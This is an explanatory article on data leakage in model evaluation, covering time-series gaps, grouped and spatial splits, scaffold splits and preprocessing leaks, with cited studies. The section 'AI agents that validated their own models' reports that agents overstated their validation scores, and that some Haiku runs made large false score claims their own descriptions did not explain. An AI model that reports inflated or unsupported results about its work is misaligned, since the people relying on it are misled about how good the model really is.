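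The terms come from finance, but the same problem occurs wherever an outcome takes time to observe. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model based on homelessness service records, with outcomes measured over 12 months. For a model built as of 1 January 2019, the newest usable outcome window began on 1 January 2018. The researchers added older windows at three-month intervals, back to 2013. Neighbouring windows overlap by nine months, so a random inner split of these records could put much of the same year in both training and validation.

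Researchers choose the length of the gap in different ways. *MarathonTS* (Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) used a 168-hour gap for hourly data because the longest outcome window and the longest feature lookback were both 168 hours. It put the same gap before the records used to decide when to stop training, a step analysts can easily forget. Two such gaps between the main parts of a 10,000-hour series remove 336 hours, or 3.4% of the data. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of price charts, divided the data into blocks of 30 trading days and used a 20-day embargo because inputs from neighbouring days covered overlapping periods. Gaps take a larger share of the data when the series is short or the analyst uses many folds.

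Purged cross-validation still trains some models on data from after the validation period. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022), which purged five days on each side of that period, notes that someone forecasting markets would not train a model this way. For some analyses, the researchers therefore trained on an earlier period and tested on a later one.

A more elaborate method, combinatorial purged cross-validation, holds out several blocks at once in every possible combination. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) used ten blocks, with the purge and the embargo both set to 21 days, and held out eight blocks at a time, which gives 45 combinations. Each block is held out in 36 of them, so the researchers could assemble 36 simulated histories. But all 36 histories come from the same ten blocks, so they contain far less information than 36 independent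 periods would.

### When ordinary cross-validation suits a time series

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo showed in 2018 that ordinary cross-validation is valid for an important class of forecasting models. Many researchers still reject random folds for any time series. *Temporal cross-validation impacts multivariate time series subsequence anomaly detection evaluation* (2025), for example, calls it "unfathomable" to train on future data and test on the past.

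Their result concerns autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own recent values:

y_t = φ_1 y_{t−1} + … + φ_p y_{t−p} + ε_t.

The analyst can turn the series into a table in which each row has the last p values as inputs and the next value as the outcome. Neighbouring rows share many values, so they are not independent. But if the model includes enough past values, its errors ε_t are independent, so the errors in the training rows carry no information about the error in a test row. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) explains that random folds are then valid.

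The result fails if the model omits a relevant predictor. For example, if a series depends on its last two values but the model uses only one, the effect of the missing value remains in the errors and makes them correlated over time. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that cross-validation then underestimates the true error. *lassopack* (2019), a guide to a package for the statistics program Stata, points out that a model with too many past values is safer in this respect because its errors remain uncorrelated. The analyst can check for correlation in the held-out errors before trusting the score.

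When these conditions hold, random folds can be better for a short series because they use the data more efficiently. With 60 monthly values, the first models in forward validation might be trained on only a year or two of data. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) cites research in which ordinary cross-validation gave better results than testing on later data in some settings. It also cites a recommendation to use blocked cross-validation for stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time.

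If the errors are correlated over a short distance, the analyst can hold out one observation at a time and leave a gap of l observations on each side. To predict observation 50 with l = 3, the model trains on observations 1 to 46 and 54 onwards. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* recommends this method for choosing a model's settings. With l = 0, the method is ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation.

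The 20-day price changes don't meet the conditions for using random folds. Their outcome windows overlap, so errors for neighbouring days are correlated even if daily price changes are independent. Bob's payments don't meet the conditions either, because his model uses many inputs besides past values of the outcome and because fraud patterns change over time.

### AI agents that validated their own models

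*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, November 2026) shows how much a random inner split can mislead when outcomes overlap. The researchers asked AI agents to predict returns on futures, which are contracts to trade something at a later date, using data with 178 features for each contract and day. They hid the dates and contract names so that the agents could not use what they had learned about market history.

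The agents had to predict how the contracts would rank by volatility-adjusted return over about 20 trading days. Each day's score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The researchers averaged these scores over four later test rounds of about a year each. They left a gap of 41 trading days after the training data so that no training outcome overlapped a test period.

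Four Claude models (Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5) each received ten prompts, with five runs per prompt. The prompts ranged from a fixed recipe to a simple request to train a model that "scores high". Of the 200 runs, 184 produced valid predictions, and in 162 of those the agent also reported a score from its own validation.

Of the 28 runs that validated on randomly chosen days, 26 claimed a score more than 0.2 above their score in the test rounds. Typical test scores were about 0.11, so these claims were roughly three times too high or worse. Among the 115 runs that validated on periods in time order, the median claim was about right, at 0.009 below the test score. Three Haiku runs in this group made large false claims that their descriptions of the validation did not explain.

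One prompt required cross-validation on consecutive days with a gap between training and validation. No agent given this prompt overstated its score by more than 0.049. The prompt also required ridge regression, a linear method that is much less able to memorise individual days than boosted trees, so this result does not isolate the effect of the gap. The accurate claims from the 115 time-ordered runs are better evidence that the validation method mattered, since those agents used many kinds of model. But the agents chose their own methods, and more careful agents may have done other things better too.

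On prompts three to nine, Sonnet validated on random days in 18 of 35 runs, Opus in five and Fable in none. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the leak and chose another split.

Random validation may have led to worse models as well as false claims. When the prompt asked for LightGBM, Sonnet and Haiku typically overstated their scores by 0.40 and 0.45, and their median test scores were 0.056 and 0.061. Opus and Fable made accurate claims and scored 0.115 and 0.107. A leaky validation set favours settings that let a model memorise neighbouring days, which could explain the difference, but the study did not vary the validation method within a single AI model. The difference was also no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

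This outcome is very different from Cai and Ye's, where random inner splits often found good models. In the futures data, outcomes overlapped so much that a model could score well in validation by memorising neighbouring days. Anyone using a random inner split should therefore first check whether neighbouring records share part of their outcomes.

Even with a gap after the training data, scores from a later period were not always a good guide to test scores. The researchers also scored the models on a practice year between the training data and the test rounds, with gaps on both sides. In that year, 96% of the valid runs had negative scores, although 98% had positive scores in all four test rounds. In related experiments on the researchers' trading platform, where agents staked virtual money on their predictions, practice scores and later scores had a correlation of −0.62 across 361 models.

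Some agents trusted the practice year over the much longer training history. Eight of them reversed their predictions to fit the practice year, five of them even though their own validation had given positive results. Of the 25 stakes on reversed predictions, 24 lost money, compared with 16 of the 714 other stakes. All of these results come from one market history, so they do not show how often a single year is this misleading.

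## Records that share a person, source or origin

The outcomes in the futures data overlapped in time. Records without such overlap can still be related, for example because they come from the same patient, customer or device.

Suppose a clinic wants to detect an illness from voice recordings and has ten recordings from each of 100 patients, half of whom are ill. Its model gives each recording the diagnosis of the most similar recording in the training set. If a random split puts 80% of the recordings in the training set, the chance that a test recording's patient has none there is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Voices are distinctive, so the most similar recording nearly always comes from the same patient, and the model gets almost every test recording right. A new patient has no recordings in the training set, so the model copies the diagnosis of a stranger who happens to sound similar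 and is right only about half the time.

A simpler model measures tremor, a real sign of the illness, and is right 80% of the time for both old and new patients. The clinic needs this model for new patients, but the model that copies would score higher on a random split.

Deleting the patient number does not solve the problem, because pitch and accent still identify the patient. A sensor that always reads slightly high, or a customer who always uses the same few shops, can be identified in the same way. Baygin and colleagues point out that holding out one recording at a time doesn't help either, because the patient's other nine recordings stay in the training data.

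### Why 1,000 records may not be 1,000 tests

Even when every test patient is new, ten recordings of one person provide less information than recordings of ten people. A patient with an unusual voice may mislead the model ten times. Suppose that G patients have m recordings each, and that ρ is the correlation between the model's losses on two recordings of the same patient. The test average is then as precise as an average over this many independent recordings:

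Gm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 100 patients each provide ten recordings and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 recordings are equivalent to 1,000/5.5, or about 182, independent ones. The standard error of the tremor model's 20% error rate is then 3.0 percentage points instead of 1.3. If ρ is 1, the recordings are equivalent to only 100 independent ones. Baygin and colleagues make this cautious assumption when they count people instead of recordings.

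Extra recordings of the same patients soon add little information. With ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number from each of the 100 patients would be worth no more than 200 independent recordings. Ten recordings from each of 200 patients would be worth 364.

One of BeyondArena's tables shows how uncertain such results can be. It contains 195 voice recordings for detecting Parkinson's disease, with several recordings per person. *Beyond IID* reports that the best entry averaged an AUC of 0.878 on people it had not seen, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across test splits. The lowest average AUC of any entry was 0.768, about one standard deviation lower, so a single split could easily rank the models wrongly.

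### How to split by group

A grouped split takes a few more steps than a random one:

1. Choose which groups to keep together, based on what will be new in use.
2. Label every record with its group, and merge groups that turn out to be the same person or source.
3. Assign whole groups at random to training and test, keeping the sizes and the mix of outcomes as similar as possible.
4. Check that no group appears on both sides.
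5. Split the training groups in the same way to choose the model's settings.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups.

The choice in the first step affects how precise the result can be. Baygin and colleagues warn that testing on unseen hospitals gives very uncertain results when there are only a few hospitals, even if each has many patients.

The analyst also has to decide how much each group should count. If one customer made 1,000 payments and 99 others made ten each, the first customer accounts for about half of an average over payments. That average may suit a bank that cares about every payment equally. If the bank wants to know how well the model works for a typical customer, it should average within each customer first, then across customers.

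Random splits are most misleading when all the records in a group share one outcome, because a model that recognises the customer can then predict the outcome exactly. If each record has its own outcome, recognising the customer only helps the model predict what is usual for that customer. Groups with one outcome also contain fewer distinct examples than records. The clinic's 1,000 recordings include only 100 diagnoses, so it should combine each patient's recordings into one prediction before counting errors.

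### Two grouped tables under random splits

*Beyond IID* tested six models on two grouped tables, using both random and grouped outer splits, to see what happens when a benchmark ignores groups. One table, musk, has 6,598 rows. Each row describes a shape that a molecule can take, and the task is to predict whether the molecule smells of musk. With random splits, almost every model had an error of zero. The other table, sat11_hand_algo_runtime, contains running times of programs that solve logic problems. Random splits also made this task much easier, but not trivial.

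The models' ranking also changed. Kendall's tau between the grouped and random rankings was 0.60 for musk and 0.49 for the running times, so about 20% and 25% of pairs changed order if there were no ties. The musk figure is hard to interpret because the models were nearly perfect on the random test, so their ranking there depended on tiny differences. The small differences between scores matter more than the change in ranking. The running times are better evidence that a random split can favour the wrong model. Two tables are too few to show how often this happens, and the researchers picked them as examples from the benchmark's 18 grouped tables.

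Even after a correct split, anything the model learned about particular customer numbers is useless, because the numbers in the test set never occurred in training. When each record has its own outcome, BeyondArena deletes the column that identifies the group. When a group shares one outcome, BeyondArena replaces the identifier with 50 summaries of the group's records, such as the average, spread or latest value of a feature. It calculates these from the new group's own records, so all of those records must be available before the prediction. This works for a bank that reviews a year of payments to judge a customer, but not for one that has to judge a new customer's first payment.

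In another experiment, the researchers turned this processing off for seven models with default settings. Assuming no ties, 2 of the 21 pairs of models changed order on tables with one outcome per group (Kendall's tau 0.81). On tables with one outcome per record, where the only change was to keep the identifier, 6 pairs changed order (tau 0.43). Five of the seven models did better on average with the processing on both kinds of table, but TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better without it, so the benchmark's main results probably understate how well TabPFN-2.6 can do on grouped tables.

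### Finding the unit that records share

Sometimes records belong to several kinds of group at once, and it isn't obvious which one matters. Gurov (2026) met this problem in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* when predicting how long new lines of code would survive in 120 software projects. Each line belongs to the commit (a saved set of changes) that added it, and also to a file, a directory and a repository, which holds the whole project.

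An early model that predicted whether a line would disappear within 90 days had an AUC of 0.92, which seemed suspiciously high. Gurov then used the same model and the same lines from one half-year, and changed only how the lines were divided between training and test. The outcome was removal, meaning a line disappeared with its file or in a large deletion. The measure was concordance, the share of pairs of lines the model orders correctly, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

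| What the split kept together | Concordance |
|---|---|
| Lines in the same file | 0.83 |
| Lines deleted in the same event | 0.77 |
| Lines from the same commit, or in the same directory | about 0.75 |
| Forward in time (training on earlier lines only) | 0.72 |

The leak came from lines added in the same commit, which often disappear together. A split by file puts lines from one commit in both the training and test sets, so if the training lines soon disappeared, the model can predict that the test lines did too. The features contained nothing from the future, because each was known when the programmer added the line.

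Other analysts can look for a shared unit by repeating the test with different groupings and seeing where the score falls. Here most of the drop occurs between the split by file and the split by commit, which suggests that the commit is the unit to keep together. Gurov concludes that shared origin matters more than shared deletion, because the commit split comes close to the forward test even though it can separate lines that were deleted together. The evidence for this is not very strong, since keeping deletion events together lowers the score almost as much. The two groupings also overlap, because two thirds of the lines from one commit that are later deleted are deleted in a single later commit.

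When Gurov compared lines only with others from the same project, concordance was still higher with the file split (0.71) than forward in time (0.61), so the leak did not arise only because the model could tell which projects delete a lot of code. The forward score in the table is the highest from five test periods, whose scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, so a typical future period would be harder to predict.

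The relation between lines of code from the same repository affected the statistics as well as the scores. In a separate analysis of 349,510 lines, Gurov estimated how 15 features were associated with removal. Allowing for this relation made the confidence intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide. For lines committed at night, the p-value rose from below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.22. Gurov also reviewed 22 published studies of how long code lasts. Ten compared groups using tests that assume independence, and none allowed for clustering.

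### Related sequences without a family name

Biological data often have no column identifying related records. Peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, can be related because they descend from a common ancestor or because chemists made one by changing a few parts of another. In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) used the sequences to infer which peptides were related. They linked two peptides if at least half of their sequence matched, then tried to keep linked peptides on the same side of the split.

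Links can form chains in which peptide A resembles B and B resembles C, although A and C have little in common. In a dense dataset, such chains can join almost everything into one group, which can't be divided between training and test without separating linked peptides. Refnd, the researchers' program, therefore cuts the network into tightly linked communities and assigns these to training or test. It then deletes any training peptide that still has a link to a test peptide.

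The researchers used 11,059 peptides to predict potency against the bacterium *E. coli*. They compared a linear model with a small neural network under a random split, a split based on the standard clustering program MMseqs2, and their own split. They matched the amounts of training data and repeated each test ten times. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured potency.

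| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| MMseqs2 clusters | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The neural network's lead disappears as the split becomes stricter. The linear model's small lead in the last row is not evidence that it is better, because the standard deviation between repetitions was almost 0.04. But a laboratory that chose the neural network for its lead in the random test might gain nothing on new families.

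The high scores on one random split came from test peptides with close relatives in the training data. The neural network's correlation was 0.729 for the 1,494 test peptides that shared at least 80% of their sequence with a training peptide, but 0.498 for the 231 whose nearest training relative shared 50% or less.

Lavertu and colleagues describe their split as probably the most realistic of the three. They did not test this on peptides discovered later, and a stricter split is not necessarily closer to real use. More usefully, they suggest choosing the threshold by collecting examples of the sequences the model will be used on, measuring how similar each one is to its nearest training sequence, and picking a threshold that gives the test set a similar distribution of similarity to the training set.

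### Nearness in space

Similarity between places usually fades with distance, so there is no natural boundary between related and unrelated places. Suppose the correlation between forest biomass (the mass of living plants) at two places halves with every 10 km between them. The best linear prediction of biomass at one place from a single measurement at the other explains a share of the variation equal to the squared correlation, which is 87% at 1 km, 25% at 10 km and 1.6% at 30 km.

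Now suppose that field teams took their measurements in tight clusters about 1 km apart, while most of the forest lies about 10 km from the nearest measurement. A random split tests predictions over 1 km and estimates that the map explains 87% of the variation, which is far too high because the true figure is closer to 25%. Holding out large blocks of land, so that test points are 30 km from any training point, gives an estimate of 1.6%, which is far too low.

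Ecologists have argued about these two errors for years. Roberts and colleagues criticised random splits for spatial data in 2017, and Ploton, Mortier and colleagues made the same case with a map of forest biomass in central Africa in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020). The map's R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the method of testing, according to a review of the dispute, *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026). The review also describes a global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) whose R² fell from 0.46 with random cross-validation to 0.19 with spatial cross-validation.

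Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 with *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They argued that researchers should test a map by taking new measurements at places chosen by probability sampling across all of it, which gives an unbiased estimate of its average error. They considered random cross-validation a possible substitute where that is impossible, but advised against using spatial cross-validation at all. In their simulations, spatial methods greatly overestimated the error when the original measurements were spread more or less at random.

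The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. Wadoux and colleagues also found in simulations that random cross-validation greatly overstates accuracy when measurements are clustered, which was the original complaint. Field data are often clustered because researchers return to accessible sites or combine data from earlier projects. So random cross-validation is a poor default for field data, even though the criticism of large blocks is correct.

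Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon forest biomass simulation with two more sampling patterns. Because the biomass was simulated, they knew the true error everywhere. They compared random folds and spatial blocks with a distance-matching method. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) explains that this method groups nearby measurements and merges the groups into folds, aiming to make the distances from test points to training points similar to those from the map's locations to the nearest measurement.

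Matching distances gave reliable estimates for random, uneven and clustered samples. All the cross-validation methods overestimated accuracy when the model had to predict a new region, because no way of splitting the existing data could reproduce the conditions there. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy only for places whose features resemble the training data. Some of them helped develop the matching method, so tests by other groups would strengthen the case for it. The principle is the same as in the advice on peptides, which is to make the test about as far from the training data as real use will be.

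### Chemical families in drug discovery

Chemists have a similar dispute about how to split molecules. A common alternative to a random split groups them by scaffold, the core structure left when the side chains are removed. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) notes that this tests whether a model can handle new core structures, but that nearly identical scaffolds can still end up in both the training and test sets.

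Researchers disagree about whether scaffold splits are strict enough. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes work by Guo and colleagues on 60 cancer cell datasets. Models scored much better on scaffold splits than on splits based on UMAP, a method that places similar molecules close together. The survey also cites Sheridan, who found that splits with very different training and test molecules were too pessimistic, and that testing on later molecules was the most realistic.

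Data from the drug companies Amgen and Novartis partly support using scaffold splits in place of splits by date when dates are missing. On these data, *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) found that scaffold splits gave scores that were, on average, closer to those on later molecules than random splits did. The comparison was noisy because each dataset had only one split by date.

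A split by date has its own bias. *Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization* (2017) points out that such a split includes only molecules chemists chose to test, which often resemble their best earlier ones. It may suit a team improving a known drug candidate, but it is too easy a test for a team searching a large library for something new.

A stricter split does not always change which method performs best. On data about compounds active against HIV, *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) found that a scaffold split lowered a random forest's AUC from 0.854 to 0.832. The ranking of methods for selecting compounds hardly changed (tau = 0.964), although MLP-based methods lost more than the others.

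Scaffold splits also make results less certain. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) tested models on 2,039 molecules with 1,102 scaffolds, and the interval for AUC was about 2.4 times as wide with scaffold splits as with random splits. The paper attributes this to the smaller number of independent groups, but that alone would make the interval only about 1.36 times as wide (the square root of 2,039/1,102). Much of the rest is probably because scaffold groups vary widely in size and differ in difficulty.

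### When most future cases come from known groups

A grouped split is misleading if most of the model's predictions in deployment will be about people in its training data. Suppose Bob's fraud model uses each customer's history and misclassifies 4% of payments by known customers and 12% of payments by new ones. Another model ignores customer history and misclassifies 7% for both groups. A grouped split tests only new customers, so the second model looks better (7% against 12%), even though Bob's model makes fewer errors on known customers.

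If 90% of next month's payments come from known customers, the history model's expected error is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%, compared with 7% for the general model. The general model is better only if known customers make fewer than 62.5% of the payments. Bob can estimate their share by choosing a past cut-off date and calculating what fraction of the next month's payments came from customers who had appeared before that date.

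Bob still needs a temporal split, but he should keep each customer's earlier payments in the training data. The test month will then contain a realistic mix of known and new customers, and he can report the error for each group. He may find it best to use the history model for known customers and the general model for new ones.

In Gurov's study, splitting by repository gave the lowest scores. That split measures how well a model works on projects it has never seen. A company that wants predictions for its existing projects should instead train on their earlier code and test on their later code.

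## Features and processing steps that leak the answer

A column that gives away the answer makes a test unreliable even when the data is split correctly. Analysts can check for this by asking whether anyone could have known each value in the table, in its current form, when the prediction was due.

Suppose a bank received a loan application on 3 March 2024 and had to predict that day whether the applicant would default within a year. In 2026, an analyst exports the bank's old loans to train a new model. The row for this loan includes the following values.

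| Column | Value in the export | Could the bank have known it on 3 March 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Income on the application form | $48,000 | Yes |
| Credit score | 540 | No, the score was 690 that day and fell after the default |
| Late payments | 4 | No, all four were on this loan |
| Interest rate | 14% | Only if the bank sets the rate before it runs the model |
| Local unemployment rate for March | 4.1% | No, the figure came out in April |
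| Start of debt collection | 9 November 2024 | No, and a blank would also be a clue |

The words "in this form" matter most for the credit score. The bank did have a score for this applicant in March 2024, but its database keeps only the latest one. Suppose that on the day they apply, future defaulters score 25 points lower on average than other borrowers, and that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50. If the bank ranks applicants by credit score alone, then

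AUC = Φ(gap / (50√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A gap of 25 points gives an AUC of 0.64. If every default then lowers the borrower's score by 100 points, the gap in the export is 125 points and the AUC is 0.96.

Random, grouped and temporal splits would all give an AUC of about 0.96, because the test rows come from the same export as the training rows. In live use the AUC would be 0.64, because new applicants have not defaulted yet.

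The remedy is to rebuild every feature as it stood at the time of the prediction. This requires a history in which each change adds a dated entry instead of overwriting the old value. The analyst sets a prediction time for each loan, looks up the latest credit score recorded before then, and counts only the late payments recorded by then. If the applicant missed a payment on 28 February but the bank's database received it on 5 March, a prediction dated 3 March should not include it, because the bank did not know about it yet. If nobody kept the history, the analyst has to drop the feature or start recording its history now and wait until there is enough to use.

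### Eight types of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that results from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. It distinguishes eight types in three groups.

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Training and test data are not fully separate | No test set; processing steps fitted to both parts; features selected using both parts; duplicates across the two parts |
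| The model uses features it should not have | One type, with no subdivisions |
| The test data do not represent the cases of interest | Training on data from after the test period; related records in training and test; biased sampling of test data |

The second group has no subdivisions because deciding whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the subject. For example, a model for predicting high blood pressure used the patient's blood pressure drugs as an input. A new patient would not be taking them yet, and the prediction is trivial for a patient who already is.

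The third group includes biased sampling, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge earlier work did not treat as leakage. For example, one study of autism diagnosis left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest. No information passed from the test data to the model, but its score was probably higher than it would be on the people it was meant to diagnose.

### What a count of 648 papers can show

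Kapoor and Narayanan also collected publications in which researchers reported such errors in their own fields. In 2023 they had 22, covering 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 publications and 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

The list shows that leakage occurs in many fields, but it cannot show how common leakage is. Of the 41 publications, 21 do not give the number of papers they examined. In the other 20, 560 of 1,014 papers (55%) had errors, but the rate ranged from 15% in one review of neuroimaging to 100% in two other reviews. A single review of legal research supplied 156 of the 560. Researchers may also be more likely to review a field when they already suspect a problem, which would make the rate too high. But most reviewers read only the papers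 and not the code, so they probably missed some errors.

The total also depends on what counts as an error. An earlier version of the survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), counted all 62 papers from a radiology review, while the current list counts 16. An error means that the evidence for a paper's conclusion is weaker than claimed, but the conclusion may still be true.

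### Civil-war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can change a conclusion. Political scientists had used logistic regression to make these predictions for decades, and several recent papers claimed that more complex models did much better. From 124 papers, Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 that predicted civil war, used a train-test split and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage, the same four that claimed an advantage for complex models.

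For each of the four papers, the table compares the best complex model with the best logistic regression, before and after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

| Study | Measure | Complex, reported | Logistic, reported | Complex, corrected | Logistic, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | AUC | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | AUC | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
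| Wang (2019) | AUC | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (2019) | Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

Muchlinski and colleagues made the error of imputing the training and test data together, filling in missing values with estimates based partly on the outcome (war or peace). More than 95% of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 features had no values there. Almost all of the model's test inputs were therefore estimates made using the answer.

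Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect in a simulation with one feature, which averaged 0 for peace and 1 for war, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. No model can exceed about 69% accuracy on such data. But when they deleted some of the values and imputed them in the same way, a random forest's accuracy rose with the share of values deleted.

In a simplified version of the calculation, the imputation replaces every missing value with the average for its outcome, so an imputed 0 always means peace and an imputed 1 always means war. If 95% of values are missing, the model's accuracy is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 69%, or about 98%. Without the leak, the model would have to guess for those 95%, and its overall accuracy would be only about 51%.

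The leak helped random forests more than logistic regression. For features such as agricultural exports as a share of GDP, the imputed values for peaceful years fell within a narrow range. A decision tree can isolate a narrow range with two splits, but a logistic regression's prediction can only rise or fall steadily as a feature increases.

Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, reused the training data that Muchlinski and colleagues had imputed, so their data had the same leak. Kaufman and colleagues' features included other researchers' records of the same wars, and details such as the rebels' aims, which were blank unless a war had begun, like the debt collection date in the loan table. Kapoor and Narayanan removed these features. They also used earlier values for population, GDP per head and type of government, which a war can change. After these corrections, no model beat the simple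 rule of predicting the previous year's outcome, which was right 97.5% of the time.

These corrections remove the evidence that complex models are better, but they do not prove that logistic regression is better. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor basis for measuring any model. New civil wars are also rare, so small differences between models' scores are weak evidence that one is better. In another of the 12 papers, the test period contained only 11 new wars, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

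### Measuring each error separately

Roth measured how much each kind of error usually matters, which the civil-war papers do not show. The study used 2,047 tables with two possible outcomes, most of them from OpenML, with a median of 1,901 rows and 18 features. For each table, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation correctly, then repeated it with the same folds and random seed but one deliberate error, so any systematic difference in AUC came from the error.

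Textbooks often warn against scaling features before splitting the data. Scaling subtracts a feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. If the analyst calculates these from the whole table, they contain information from the test rows. In Roth's experiments, scaling before the split changed the AUC by 0.000 on average. Using the full data to encode categories as numbers raised the AUC by 0.0006 for logistic regression.

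Scaling matters so little partly because a feature's average over the training set is close to its average over the whole table. With 1,901 rows, each training set has about 1,521, and the two averages typically differ by √(1/1,521 − 1/1,901), or about 0.011 standard deviations. Using the whole table's average therefore shifts the feature by the same tiny amount in every row, and the shift contains no information about the outcomes.

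Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome of its records, such as the default rate for each occupation. When Roth calculated these averages from the full data, the AUC rose by an average of 0.021 across 1,208 tables with categorical features, and it rose in 80% of them.

Duplicated records also inflated the scores, especially for models that can memorise individual rows. If a model has memorised every training row, and a share q of the test rows also appear in training, its accuracy rises from a, its accuracy on unseen rows, to q + (1 − q)a. With a = 80% and q = 10%, accuracy rises to 82%. Roth's table below gives the average rise in AUC divided by the standard deviation of the rise across data tables, so a larger number means a more consistent rise, but not necessarily a larger one.

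| Model | 5% duplicated | 10% duplicated | 30% duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (a simple probability model) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Single decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

Duplicates raised a decision tree's AUC by 0.011 more than logistic regression's at 5% duplication, and by 0.064 more at 30%, so they can change which model appears best. They affected XGBoost less than the random forest, probably because XGBoost's default settings limit how closely it can fit single rows. However, Roth tested XGBoost and naive Bayes on only about half as many tables as the other models, so exactly how they compare with the others is less certain.

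Analysts sometimes create near-duplicates themselves when one outcome is rare. A method called SMOTE makes artificial examples of the rare class by mixing each real example with a similar one. If the analyst runs it before the split, some artificial training rows are partly copies of test rows. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, tested this on a popular dataset for predicting which telephone customers will leave. Running SMOTE before the split raised the F1 score by an average of 13.1 percentage points across ten kinds of model. About 36% of the artificial rows were made partly from test rows. Giving more weight to the rare class instead caused no such inflation, even when the rest of the processing was the same.

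### When a small average hides a large effect

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026), a smaller benchmark, found similar averages. It compared correct and leaky versions of five steps on eight datasets, using three kinds of model. On average, target encoding on the full data raised the AUC by 0.024, feature selection by 0.019, and copying 20% of the test rows into training by 0.015. The leaky versions of scaling and of filling gaps with a column's median had almost no effect.

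The close match with Roth's 0.021 for target encoding is partly a coincidence, because Roth encoded the tables' own categories, while Sharma added a meaningless one with about five records per value. For the feature selection test, Sharma added 150 to 300 columns of random noise. These experiments show what a leak can do when the data contain noise to exploit, but eight datasets altered this way cannot show how large the effect usually is.

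The effect of leaky target encoding depends on the data. It raised the AUC by 0.098 on a survey about extramarital affairs, but by almost nothing on a wine dataset where the correct AUC was already 0.997. The size of the categories mattered too. Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome of its records, so in a category with c records, each record's own outcome makes up about 1/c of that average. In Sharma's tests with logistic regression, the AUC rose by 0.059 with two records per category and by only 0.006 with fifty. Leaky target encoding is therefore much riskier for postcodes, which may have few records each, than for a column with three values.

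The median imputation result also differs sharply from the civil-war case, where imputation ruined the test. Sharma's medians used only the inputs, whereas Muchlinski and colleagues' procedure used the outcomes. Whether a step uses the outcomes is a better guide to the risk of leakage than its name.

The risk of leakage from feature selection grows with the number of features relative to the number of records. With 100 records, a useless feature has about a 0.24% chance of a correlation with the outcome stronger than 0.3 in either direction. Among 20 useless features, the chance of finding at least one such correlation is about 5%. Among 10,000, an analyst can expect to find about 24. If the analyst selects these features using all 100 records, including the test records, they will appear to predict the test outcomes too. Their apparent value disappears in the test if the analyst selects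 them using only the training records.

Roth also found that selecting features before the split raised the AUC more when tables had many features relative to records. The average increase was only 0.001 across 72 ordinary tables, but 0.018 across 49 tables with more than one feature for every ten records. The increase reached 0.10 on some tables with about as many features as records. Genetic studies can have many more features than patients, so the average over ordinary tables doesn't show how large the increase would be for them. Avoiding this leak takes almost no extra work, because a scikit-learn pipeline refits the processing steps within each fold.

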